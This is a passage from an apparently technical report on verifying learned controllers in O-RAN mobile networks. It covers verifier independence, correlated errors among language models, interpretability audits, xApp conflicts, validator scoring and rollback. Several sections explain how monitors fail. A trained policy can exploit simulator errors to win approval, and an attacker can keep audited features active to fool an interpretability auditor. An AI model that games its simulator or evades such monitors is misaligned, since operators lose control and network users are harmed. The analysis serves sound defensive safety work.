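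The proof assumes that the controller receives the true loads. If B's load is 0.85 but an old reading shows 0.60, the controller may move 20% of A's users into a nearly full cell. The controller would still satisfy the property, which only describes how it responds to its inputs.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Solvers can eliminate many cases together, but the work can still grow exponentially.

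Repeated decisions make this worse, because each action changes the controller's next input. To prove a property of a sequence, the solver needs a copy of the neural network for every step and a model of how the mobile network responds between steps. The slicing agent that Soundrarajan and colleagues studied makes 40 decisions in 10 seconds. Even if its neural network had only one unit with two cases, the sequence would have up to 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of cases.

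Reachability analysis works with ranges instead of listing individual cases, but it usually has to make each range slightly too wide to avoid leaving anything out. If every step widened the range by 10%, the range would be about 45 times too wide after 40 steps. The analysis might then fail to confirm that a safe controller is safe.

Soundrarajan and colleagues consider these methods too slow to run alongside an xApp and instead use their decision tree, which provides no formal proof. They base this judgement on earlier research and report no solver times for the slicing agent, so it is unknown how long a proof about the agent would take.

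An operator can avoid much of the difficulty by proving a property of a simple filter placed after the learned model. VeriRAN's shield, for example, enforces a minimum share of capacity for each slice. Under stress the three minimums add up to 70%, so the shield can always satisfy them together. Only one minimum rises under stress, by 15 percentage points, which is within the shield's limit on changes from one second to the next. This arithmetic holds for any proposal from a model of any size. It guarantees each slice's minimum share of capacity but not its latency.

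## How independent the verifier is

VeriRAN's shield only applies fixed rules, but most verifiers share more with the policy generator. They may read the same records, use the same simulator or come from the same supplier. A mistake in anything the two share can both cause a bad proposal and keep the verifier from detecting it.

Suppose a policy generator makes 10,000 proposals, 2% of them (200) are unsafe, and the verifier misses 10% of unsafe proposals. If its misses are unrelated to what made the proposals unsafe, 20 get through, or 0.2% of all proposals. Now suppose half of the unsafe proposals come from a stale record that shows a busy cell as half empty, and the verifier reads the same record. The verifier then misses all 100 of those and 10% of the other 100, so 110 get through, or 1.1% of all proposals.

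A better model would hardly help this verifier, because the 100 unsafe proposals from the stale record would still get through even if the verifier caught all the others. A cruder verifier with its own up-to-date readings would do better than this one, even if it missed half of all unsafe proposals. Laboratory tests could also mislead the operator, because a test with accurate records would show a miss rate of 10%, but the rate in service would be 55%.

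### Model, data, measurement and organisation

A verifier can be independent of the policy generator in four ways.

| Independence of | What differs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The method or software that predicts an action's effects | Both use a simulator that leaves out a hill |
| Data | The records used for training and calibration | Both learned from months in which the neighbouring cell never failed |
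| Measurement | The source of live readings | Both read a load counter that is stuck at 40% |
| Organisation | The team or company that builds and controls the component | One supplier misreads the operator's limit and builds the error into both |

A separate component may be independent in only one of these ways. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, for example, fresher data may have mattered more than the verifier's separation from the policy generator. Some sharing is unavoidable because both components have to describe the same network and work to the same limits.

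### Programs that fail together

Engineers have long hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two American universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random cases. It failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

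The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of cases. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 of the million cases. Instead, two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

In the published counts for pairs of programs, one program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed in all 323 of those cases. The Irvine program's overall failure rate was below 0.1%, so someone using it to check the Virginia program would have expected almost perfect protection, yet it would have been wrong every time the Virginia program failed. Comparing the two programs' outputs could still have caught some of these failures if their wrong outputs differed.

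About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for instance, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, but computer rounding can make the results differ. Knight and Leveson suggest that common faults arise because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because testing removes individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. They did not blame the specification for the common faults they examined. In their preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so having programmers at separate institutions had not prevented shared mistakes.

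The experiment covered one problem and short programs, written mostly by students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that separate versions may be less reliable together than the independence assumption predicts, but they did not conclude that such versions are useless. Some supporters of the technique disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

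Independence is also very hard to prove when failures are rare. If a policy generator and a verifier each fail once in 100,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion cases. Confirming that rate would take far more than 10 billion tests. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the level of reliability life-critical software needs.

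### Shared errors among language models

Some systems use one language model to write a configuration and another to review it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

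Suppose a verifier answers each question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. On questions that both the verifier and the model it was checking got wrong, it would have approved about 60% of the wrong answers. The researchers found this effect when they used one model to grade others, as the grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company.

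Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using more accurate models for both the policy generator and the verifier could therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

Adding more models does not necessarily make the verifier more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

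Forecasting is closer to what a verifier does when it predicts KPIs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the models' correlation may come from surprising events, which make every forecaster look wrong at once.

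Choosing dissimilar models may reduce shared errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. They also measured shared wrong answers on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar, so even dissimilar models shared more errors than expected by chance. They have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

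None of these studies involved network control, and a network verifier does not have to be a language model. Batfish, for example, follows rules that engineers wrote, so it is less likely to make the same errors as a language model.

### Training and testing in the same simulator

A learning algorithm searches for actions that score highly in its simulator, including some that score highly because of errors in the simulator rather than because they are good.

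Suppose an operator wants to put ten of 100 cells to sleep overnight. The simulator is right about 95 of the 100. For the other five, it leaves out a hill and predicts that a neighbouring cell can easily serve their users, when that cell would actually overload. Ten cells chosen at random would include an average of 0.5 of these five. A trained policy could include all five, because they are the easiest cells to switch off in the simulator. A verifier that uses the same simulator would make the same error and approve all five.

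Rerunning the simulation would not expose this error, because the hill would be missing every time. The verifier needs a different simulator or results from the real network.

Zhang and colleagues trained a policy that puts cells to sleep, using only simulated episodes from OpenTwin. They replayed 93 episodes 60 times and tested the policy on 23 others. The training reward included the safe region that OpenTwin's approval gate later enforces. With an error budget of 0.30, the gate approved a fifth of this policy's proposals but only 0.3% of those from a deliberately unsafe policy, which switched off the most heavily loaded cell.

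The gate is only partly independent of the policy, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as an independent safety layer. The test episodes came from the same twin as the training episodes, so a mistake in the twin could have raised the policy's score in both. The deliberately unsafe policy is also an easy case because its bad proposals look bad in the twin. The harder case is a dangerous proposal from a trained policy, which would look good there.

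The gate has some protection against a policy that exploits errors in the twin, because it uses a separate formula and widens its range after misses. Repeated misses would therefore lead it to approve fewer actions, but only after some had already affected users. The experiment did not test whether the policy exploited such errors, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### What the decision-tree verifier checks

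The decision tree that Soundrarajan and colleagues (October 2025) placed beside their slicing agent is a different kind of model from the agent, but it largely uses the same data and measurements. The agent manages three slices, one each for broadband, low-latency services and simple devices such as sensors. The tree infers a user's slice from the same three KPIs the agent receives: data rate, number of packets sent and amount of data waiting in the queue. The researchers trained the tree on a sample less than 0.1% the size of the agent's training data.

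The operator already knows which slice each user belongs to, so the inferred slice is only useful for comparison. The tree's accuracy was 0.82 for one agent and 0.91 for the other, well above the 0.33 expected from guessing among three equally common slices. Soundrarajan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the agents operate robustly. But the slices carry different kinds of traffic, so a tree might distinguish them even if the agent served one of them badly. The data for the 0.82 result were also partly synthetic, because the researchers had few samples for that agent and generated more.

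The tree's inputs do not include the agent's next action, so for the same KPIs it gives the same output whether the agent is about to assign a slice 5 PRBs or 50. A bad assignment can affect the result only after it has changed the users' KPIs. The tree therefore tests whether the network's behaviour is consistent with what the agent learned, but it cannot show that an action is safe.

A single mismatch would not justify blocking an action. The agent acts four times a second, so if the tree checked a user at every decision, there would be about 43 mismatches a minute at an accuracy of 0.82, and about 22 at 0.91, even if the agent were working properly. A lasting rise in the mismatch rate would be more informative, but the study does not report how reliably the tree detects a faulty agent.

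Because the tree and the agent use the same measurements, a faulty counter could cause errors in both. If a base station reported empty queues when they were full, the agent might give a slice too few PRBs, and the tree might not flag the mistake.

### Control requests that had no effect

A verifier must also confirm that an approved action took place. Zhang and colleagues tested a release of OpenAirInterface, the open-source 5G software, and found that all of its E2 control functions reported success without passing the request to the scheduler or any other component that could carry it out. An xApp could send a command and receive confirmation without having any effect on the network.

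A base station that acknowledges a request without carrying it out can distort a verifier's later decisions. Suppose the verifier predicts that moving some users will raise cell B's load from 45% to 70%. The base station acknowledges the request but moves nobody, and the load stays at 45%. A verifier that treats the acknowledgement as proof that the users moved will record an error of 25 percentage points and may lower its next prediction to match. If it does, and the next move happens, it will underestimate the load.

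The opposite error occurred when the researchers connected equipment that used a different version of E2. The controller misread the acknowledgement as a missing one, so it did not tell the xApp that the action had taken effect. If an xApp then repeated a request to move 30% of a cell's users, it would move 51% in total, because the second request would apply to the remaining 70%.

This is why OpenTwin confirms actions at the scheduler, which assigns the PRBs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with srsRAN, another open-source base station, which had 51 PRBs available. When they requested 30% of them, the scheduler assigned 15, the largest whole number within that limit. It followed the same rule for every other percentage they requested.

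The scheduler's report still comes from the base station, so an error there could cause the verifier to give a wrong result. The operator could also compare the report with a measurement taken elsewhere, such as the data rate at users' phones.

These tests found seven incompatibilities, some of which crashed the controller. Five could not have appeared with equipment from a single vendor, because a vendor that develops the controller and the base station together builds the same assumptions into both. Using several suppliers exposed those assumptions, but it also made them cause failures.

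### Auditing a language model against 3GPP rules

All the checks described so far examine a proposal or its results. *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, a July 2026 paper from researchers at Brunel University London, proposes examining the reasons for a decision instead. A model may make the right handover decision because it has recognised the condition in the 3GPP specification, or because of a coincidence in its training data that may not last.

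The researchers turn conditions from the specification into predicates, short programs that return true or false. One predicate covers the A3 event, a handover condition that holds when a neighbouring cell's adjusted signal is stronger than the current cell's by more than a set margin. If the neighbour is 5 dB stronger and the margin is 3 dB, the predicate returns true. The audit has three steps:

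1. **Locate.** A second learned model, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the language model's internal activity into features, of which only a few are active at a time. The auditor looks for features that are active when a predicate is true and weak when it is false.
2. **Test dependence.** The auditor removes those features and checks whether the related decisions get much worse than they do after removing the same number of random features.
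3. **Check each decision.** While the model is in service, the auditor checks whether the relevant features are active and whether the decision follows the rule.

When the A3 condition holds, the last step has three possible results:

| A3 features | Model's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Hand over | Consistent |
| Inactive | Either | Shortcut |
| Active | Do not hand over | Routing failure |

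In monitoring mode, the system raises an alert when shortcuts and routing failures become too common. In gating mode, it blocks each such decision and falls back on the standard 3GPP procedure.

The researchers adapted Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to answer questions about recorded 4G signalling. It answered 59.2% of 1,000 test questions correctly. The table shows the effect of removing features.

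| Features removed | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features linked to a predicate | All | 59.2% | 4.2% |
| Same number of random features | All | 59.2% | 46.8% |
| 58 handover features | Handover | 96% | 0% |

Removing the handover features reduced accuracy on other questions by 8.5 percentage points. Removing 58 random features changed accuracy by less than two points in either group. This is good evidence that the model's correct handover answers depended on those features.

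The experiment is much weaker evidence that the audit would make a network safer. It tested the first two steps on recorded questions, and the researchers have yet to measure how often live decisions fail the third step or how often those failures are real errors. A model can also contain the right concepts and still make bad decisions. The proportion of features linked to a predicate was similar in all eight language models the researchers examined, including two that answered fewer than one question in ten correctly.

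Following the rule can be the wrong choice. If a neighbouring cell has a strong signal but is almost full, a good policy might leave the user in the current cell even though the A3 condition holds. The audit would classify that as a routing failure, and in gating mode the standard procedure might then move the user into the crowded cell.

The method works only on language models, so it cannot examine most other learned models in radio networks, including the reinforcement-learning agents that control slices.

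### Who audits the auditor

*Can We Trust AI in 6G?* gives three reasons to trust the auditor. Each verdict refers to a particular clause of a 3GPP specification, so a person can trace it. Engineers can test the auditor on two models built for the purpose, one that relies on a shortcut and one that follows the rule. And the auditor can block a decision but cannot make one, so an error it misses leaves the network no worse off than without an audit.

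A verdict is traceable through only part of the system, because the sparse autoencoder is itself a learned model. In the experiment, it learned from the audited model's internal activity on questions from the same collection of recordings. It may become less accurate when radio conditions change, which is also when the audited model is most likely to fail. An attacker who knows which features the auditor reads could keep them active while the model decides on some other basis.

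Testing the auditor on models with known flaws is the strongest of the three ideas, and it would work for other verifiers too. An operator could regularly submit proposals it knows to be unsafe and count how many the verifier approves. The researchers have proposed this test but not yet run it.

The claim that a missed error does no extra harm assumes the operator does not relax its other safeguards. An operator that trusts the auditor might stop requiring human review or give the model more cells to control, and a missed error could then do more damage than before.

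### The Meta and Azure outages

Two large companies have had outages in which an automatic check failed to stop a harmful change, but none of these outages involved a learned policy.

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, engineers at Facebook, now Meta, issued a command to assess the capacity of the network that connects its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) reported that it had an audit tool to stop such commands, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one. The company has not published details of the bug, according to Communications of the ACM.

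*How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by a Meta engineer, describes an outage that lasted about six hours and also affected the company's internal tools. A verifier or rollback system that depends on the network it protects could become unreachable in the same way, just when engineers need it.

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that delivers websites and other online content, had two outages in October 2025. Microsoft traced the one on 9 October to a customer's configuration change two days earlier, which triggered a software defect and created incompatible data. The protection system initially blocked the data from spreading, but staff bypassed it during a manual clean-up, and the data spread beyond the sites Microsoft uses for early testing.

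On 29 October, an accidental configuration change left many of the service's servers unable to load correctly. Microsoft said in its review, quoted by InfoQ (2025), that it had mechanisms to validate changes and block faulty ones, but the change spread anyway. The Stack reported that Microsoft took more than eight hours to fully resolve the outage.

A checker that approves everything can go unnoticed for a long time, because it gives the same results as a working one until someone submits a harmful change. Engineers might have found the bug in Facebook's audit tool by regularly testing it on a copy of the system with commands known to be harmful.

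Such tests would not have prevented the outage of 9 October, because the check worked and staff then bypassed it. Preventing a bypass would require equipment that accepts no change without the verifier's approval, even from engineers making repairs. The operator would then need another safe way to make urgent repairs when the verifier is out of service.

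## What can change or interact after approval

Even if the equipment accepts only approved changes, a correct verdict can become wrong before the change takes effect. The verifier checks a proposal against the state of the network at one moment. By the time the base station acts, traffic may have risen, a neighbouring cell may have failed, or another application may have changed the same cells. In the test network where switching a cell off took 10 to 20 seconds, an xApp could have made up to 20 decisions in that time if it acted once a second, or up to 2,000 if it acted every 10 ms.

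The policy generator can change too. In their review of language models in network operations, Zhang and colleagues classify control systems by how their behaviour changes over time, from fixed rules to models that update themselves continuously. They warn that continuous updating increases the need for monitoring and safety constraints. If an operator approves such a model, the approval covers only the current version, and a different one may be running within days.

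### Two safe actions that overload a cell

Suppose cells A, B and C have equal capacity, and the operator limits PRB utilization to 85%. B is nearly empty, and an energy-saving rApp proposes putting it to sleep. The verifier predicts that B's users will move to C. A load-balancing xApp proposes moving users who account for 30 percentage points of A's load to B. The verifier checks each proposal against the current state of the network, and both pass.

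| Situation | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 10% | 60% |
| Only the sleep action | 80% | Off | 70% |
| Only the load balancing | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Both, if the moved users go on to C | 50% | Off | 100% |
| Both, if the moved users return to A | 80% | Off | 70% |

If both actions run, the result depends on where the moved users are. If C has the strongest remaining signal for them, it receives 40 points of load instead of 10 and fills up. If they return to A, no cell exceeds the limit, but A is as busy as before and these users have changed cells twice.

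The order also matters. If B goes to sleep first, the xApp will try to hand users over to a cell that is off. In the reverse order, one application hands users to a cell and another then switches it off, which *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) describes as something a network cannot tolerate.

A verifier could catch this conflict by checking the second proposal against the network as it will be after the first is applied. It would need a list of approved actions that have not yet taken effect. The list would have to cover both controllers, because rApps and xApps run on separate ones.

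*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (2026) models the same pair of applications and requires every sleeping cell to keep at least one active neighbour. That rule would not be enough in the example above, where B keeps two active neighbours and C can still fill up. The model also sets a minimum time before the rApp can switch a cell again, and limits the xApp to changing each cell's handover bias one step at a time. These limits slow down a conflict, giving a verifier more time to notice it.

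### Recording the assumptions behind an approval

Belter and Głąbowski, who separate predicting an action's outcome from deciding whether to allow it, also argued in September 2026 that an approval can expire. A digital twin might correctly predict at 1:00 that B can sleep safely under the conditions at that time. If another application sends users to B at 1:01, that prediction no longer justifies switching B off.

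They propose an assurance layer between the controllers and the network. It stores each decision as an action, a set of assumptions α and a set of dependencies δ, which are the resources, limits and other controllers that the decision relies on. The decision is valid at time *t* only if

State(t) ⊨ α and Dependencies(t) ≈ δ

The first condition means that the network's state at that time satisfies the assumptions. The second means that the dependencies have not changed beyond acceptable limits.

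For the decision to put B to sleep, the record might contain these assumptions:

- B's load is at most 15%.
- C's load is at most 75%.
- No other application is sending users to B.

Approving the xApp's proposal immediately breaks the third assumption, and the first fails once the users arrive. The layer would then withdraw the approval for the sleep action, even though neither application made a mistake.

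After a conflict, the layer can modify, delay or reject an action, or roll it back if it has already run. In Belter and Głąbowski's example, an energy controller has permission to switch off a carrier, a block of spectrum that a cell transmits on. Another controller then predicts a rise in traffic, so the layer reduces the carrier's power instead of switching it off. The layer chooses between competing actions based on how critical the service is, the operator's policy priorities, how urgent each action is, and how easily it can be reversed.

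Learned models usually cannot list their own assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski therefore suggest collecting the assumptions from the operator's rules, a snapshot of the network at the time of the decision, methods that estimate which inputs influenced the model, and records of when similar decisions worked. If the list is incomplete, the layer can treat the approval as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same.

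It is difficult to decide how much change is acceptable. Load varies from second to second, so the rApp could hardly ever act if a one-point rise in B's load cancelled the approval, but a tolerance of 30 points would let through the conflict in the example. The scheme also cannot withdraw an approval when an unrecorded assumption stops being true, such as the assumption that another cell covers emergency calls in the area.

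The extra check also takes time, and the model's calculation, the check and the base station's response must all fit within one control loop. In a one-second loop, if the xApp's model takes 600 ms and the command takes 200 ms, the check can take at most 200 ms. Comparing every pair of controllers also becomes slow as their number grows, since 10 controllers form 45 pairs and 50 form 1,225. Belter and Głąbowski propose comparing only controllers that share a dependency and doing the slower analysis in the background. They have not tested any of this, and they write that the layer's speed and scalability "must be established experimentally".

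### Measured conflicts between xApps

The O-RAN Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that are visibly connected, as when one application switches off a cell and another sends users to it. In an implicit conflict, the parameters have no visible connection, so this type is the hardest to detect. Most of the measurements are of direct conflicts.

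*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct conflict between two xApps, produced with real radio transmission. The experiment used one base station and three phones. Each xApp divided the PRBs between two slices every 10 seconds. One favoured a priority slice according to its share of the phones, and the other always split the PRBs evenly.

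With one phone in each slice, both xApps' formulas give each slice 50%, so they don't conflict. When a third phone joined the priority slice, the first xApp's formula gave that slice about 58%, while the other still gave it 50%. This small difference made every phone's throughput swing. In one run, a phone's throughput moved between about 10 and 24 Mbps. A test with only the first two phones would have found no problem with either xApp or with the pair.

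The researchers then had the controller reject the second xApp's commands whenever the two disagreed. The table gives averages over ten runs of each kind.

| | Mean throughput | Standard deviation over time |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict left alone | 14.2 Mbps | 2.96 Mbps |
| First xApp has priority | 15.1 Mbps | 0.65 Mbps |

The variation fell by 78% while the average barely changed, so a verifier that checked only average throughput would have missed most of the problem. But with the remedy, the operator gives up the even split whenever the xApps disagree.

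In *PACIFISTA*, Brach del Prever and colleagues ran a throughput xApp and an energy-saving xApp together on the Colosseum emulator. Throughput was about 50% lower than with the throughput xApp alone, yet the base station used more PRBs than with the energy-saving xApp alone, so neither goal was met. Both xApps drew random allocations around a fixed average every 250 ms, so the test shows how alternating commands affect a network, but not how two xApps would behave if each reacted to the other's effects.

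They also found a 16% loss of broadband throughput between two xApps that made similar allocations. In the same comparison, the low-latency slice received 51% more PRBs and its queue shrank by 84%. An operator would have to decide which slice matters more before calling this conflict harmful.

Testing every combination of applications (xApps) would take too many runs. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) instead combines measurements of each xApp running alone. When two xApps set the same parameter, the latest command always applies, so the xApp that sends commands more often has more influence. The method therefore weights each xApp in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the time between its commands. If an energy-saving xApp acts every 2 seconds and a throughput xApp every 10, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

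They tested this with three emulated phones and three timing combinations. For throughput, the largest gap between the predicted and measured cumulative distributions ranged from 0.08 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the PRB allocation it reached 0.45, because the energy-saving xApp always left enough PRBs to meet demand and so rarely pushed the allocation as low as predicted. The researchers warn that accuracy may fall when the xApps respond strongly to each other. The method also needs a shared parameter, so it would not cover the sleeping cell and the load balancer.

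Some conflicts may not be worth resolving. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, simulated four xApps and estimated the cost and benefit of intervening in each conflict. Their system postponed a decision in 66.8% of conflict episodes, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated 13.4%. By their own measure, each intervention yielded 3.9 times the net benefit of one made under a rule of always intervening. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) reports a similar result for a conflict between two xApps over transmit power. Waiting to see whether signal strength recovered by itself avoided 30% of unnecessary interventions.

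Waiting makes sense when the harm is a slightly weaker signal for a few seconds, but not when an area may lose emergency coverage. Another option is to test both actions in a digital twin and choose the better one, but *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) points out that the twin may no longer match the network.

Applications from different vendors can also work together. In the multi-vendor test in *Energy Saving and Traffic Steering Use Case and Testing by O-RAN RIC*, coordinating an energy-saving rApp with a traffic-steering xApp saved about 25% of the energy used by the capacity carriers, which the rApp can switch off. Accessibility, which measures whether users can connect, stayed at 99.999%, but this does not show whether their connections became slower.

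### Sharma's scoring of the emergency cell

The table applies the six dimensions of Sharma's scheme, published in July 2026, to the autonomous rApp that would switch off an area's only emergency cell. The points for each dimension are its score multiplied by its weight.

| Dimension | Range of scores | Weight | Score here | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 1 (one element) to 4 (whole network) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
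| Type of action | 0 (read data) to 4 (shut down) | 1.0 | 3 (deactivate) | 3 |
| Service affected | 1 (simple devices) to 4 (emergency) | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Autonomy of the agent | 0 (advice only) to 2 (autonomous) | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 (immediate) to 2 (irreversible) | 1.0 | 1 (delayed) | 1 |
| Recent pattern | 0 (normal) to 2 (reversals or a burst of changes) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | **13** |

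The total determines the response:

| Level | Points | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–4 | Run the action and log it |
| Medium | 5–8 | Check it against permitted ranges |
| High | 9–12 | Ask one independent validator |
| Critical | 13 or more | Ask three validators; two must agree, or all three for emergency service |

In Sharma's example, one validator agrees because the cell has no traffic. The other two disagree, one because no other cell provides emergency coverage and the other because the action would break a minimum-coverage agreement. The system blocks the action and notifies the operator.

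Sharma writes that the total exceeds the critical threshold, but the total only just reaches it. In the earlier test network, switching a cell back on took effect almost at once. An operator there could reasonably score the action as immediately reversible, which would lower the total to 12. The system would then use only one validator, and if that was the one that checks only traffic, the cell would be switched off.

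Missing validators could have the same effect. If too few respond to a critical decision in time, the scheme falls back on one validator's verdict. The paper also gives conflicting rules for when no suitable validator exists. One rule refers high and critical actions to the operator, while the other lets high-level actions proceed after a check of permitted ranges.

The score does not depend on whether other cells cover the same area, so a cell with emergency service gets 13 points whether it is the only one there or one of five. An operator whose cells all carry emergency service would therefore need three validators every time it switched one off. Sharma suggests that operators without learned validators could use simple rules, such as never switching off the last cell that carries emergency service. That rule would have stopped the action in the example without any scoring.

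The scheme searches only for direct conflicts. It compares pending decisions about the same piece of equipment and checks whether they change one parameter in opposite ways, or whether one switches something on and another switches it off. If it finds a conflict, the action for the more critical service goes first, and urgency, the agent's record, the operator's rules and the order of submission settle any ties. Moving users to B and putting B to sleep change different parameters, so the search would probably miss that conflict. The score for recent patterns could catch applications that keep undoing each other's changes, but only after they have started doing so.

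Sharma matched the scheme's features to known threats and to articles of the EU AI Act, but has not tested it on a network. Sharma warns that the scheme may block valid actions and that small changes in the weights can move a decision to another level. Sharma therefore recommends that operators first run the scheme only to log its verdicts, and use the results to set the thresholds.

### Shadow operation

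That logging mode is a form of shadow operation, in which a component receives live data but its output does not affect the network. An operator can run either the verifier or the policy generator this way.

If the verifier runs in shadow while the generator's actions take effect, the operator sees the outcome of every proposal, including those the verifier would have refused. The operator can then count false approvals and false refusals under real conditions, and can also see how the verifier handles late or missing readings, which a test on clean records may not reveal. However, users experience the effects of every unsafe proposal.

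CrossCheck's four-week run beside a live controller was a test of this kind, and it produced no false alarms. At one check every five minutes, four weeks would contain 8,064 checks. If the checks were independent, zero false alarms would put the true false-alarm rate below about 0.04% with 95% confidence. But successive checks of the same network resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than that.

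Running the generator in shadow mode is safer for users, but its proposals are never applied. Suppose it runs every five minutes and proposes at 1:00 that B go to sleep. Because B stays on, the generator will probably repeat the proposal at 1:05, and by 2:00 the log may contain twelve copies of one decision. The log cannot show whether C would have given users a good signal, or whether the generator would have woken B in time for the morning traffic.

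### Trials on a few cells

An operator can learn how users and equipment respond to a policy only by letting it act on the real network. In a trial, the operator applies the policy to a few cells and extends it in stages if the results are good. The operator may find that users watch higher-quality video once they have more capacity, or that one vendor's base station ignores a command.

Trial cells affect their neighbours, which makes the results hard to interpret. Suppose two neighbouring cells are both at 60% load, and the operator tries a load-balancing policy on one and uses the other for comparison. If the policy moves 10 points of load, the trial cell falls to 50% and the other rises to 70%. The trial cell now looks 20 points better, although the total load is the same. The operator should therefore measure the trial cells and their neighbours together, and compare periods with and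 without the policy.

A small trial can also make a policy look safer than it will be at full scale. If one cell with a load of 18% sleeps while its six neighbours stay awake, each neighbour takes on about 3 percentage points of load. When the policy runs everywhere, three of those neighbours may be asleep too, so the other three would each take on about 6 points from this cell, plus traffic from the other sleeping cells.

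A trial may miss rare problems. If a policy overloads each cell on an average of one night in 100, a two-week trial on five cells (70 cell-nights) has about a 49% chance of producing no overloads (0.99⁷⁰), assuming the cell-nights are independent.

Staged release also depends on every stage testing the same change. The first five phases of Rogers' upgrade did not test the deletion that caused its outage. Staff can also skip the stages, as Microsoft employees did before the Azure outage of 9 October 2025.

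### Rollback

Rollback restores the earlier settings after an action goes wrong, and it can also help an operator find the cause of a problem. If C's load rises after B goes to sleep, the cause may be the sleep action or a football match. If the load falls again when B wakes up, the sleep action is the more likely cause, especially if this happens on several nights.

Belter and Głąbowski note that the system needs a record of the previous state and a procedure for returning to it. Some changes cannot be directly reversed and need a different action to compensate for them. Other controllers may also have acted in the meantime. If the load balancer changed its handover settings while B slept, waking B creates a combination of settings that the verifier has never checked, rather than restoring the old network.

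Rollback begins only after someone or something notices the harm. Suppose an area averages two emergency calls an hour, and its only emergency cell turns off. If the operator reviews KPIs every 15 minutes and needs another minute to wake the cell, there is about a 41% chance that at least one call fails during those 16 minutes. The delay could be much longer in practice, because a cell that is off does not record the calls it misses. The operator would need another source of information, such as a test phone in the area.

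Even a quick rollback cannot connect calls that have already failed, such as the 911 calls that the AT&T outage blocked.
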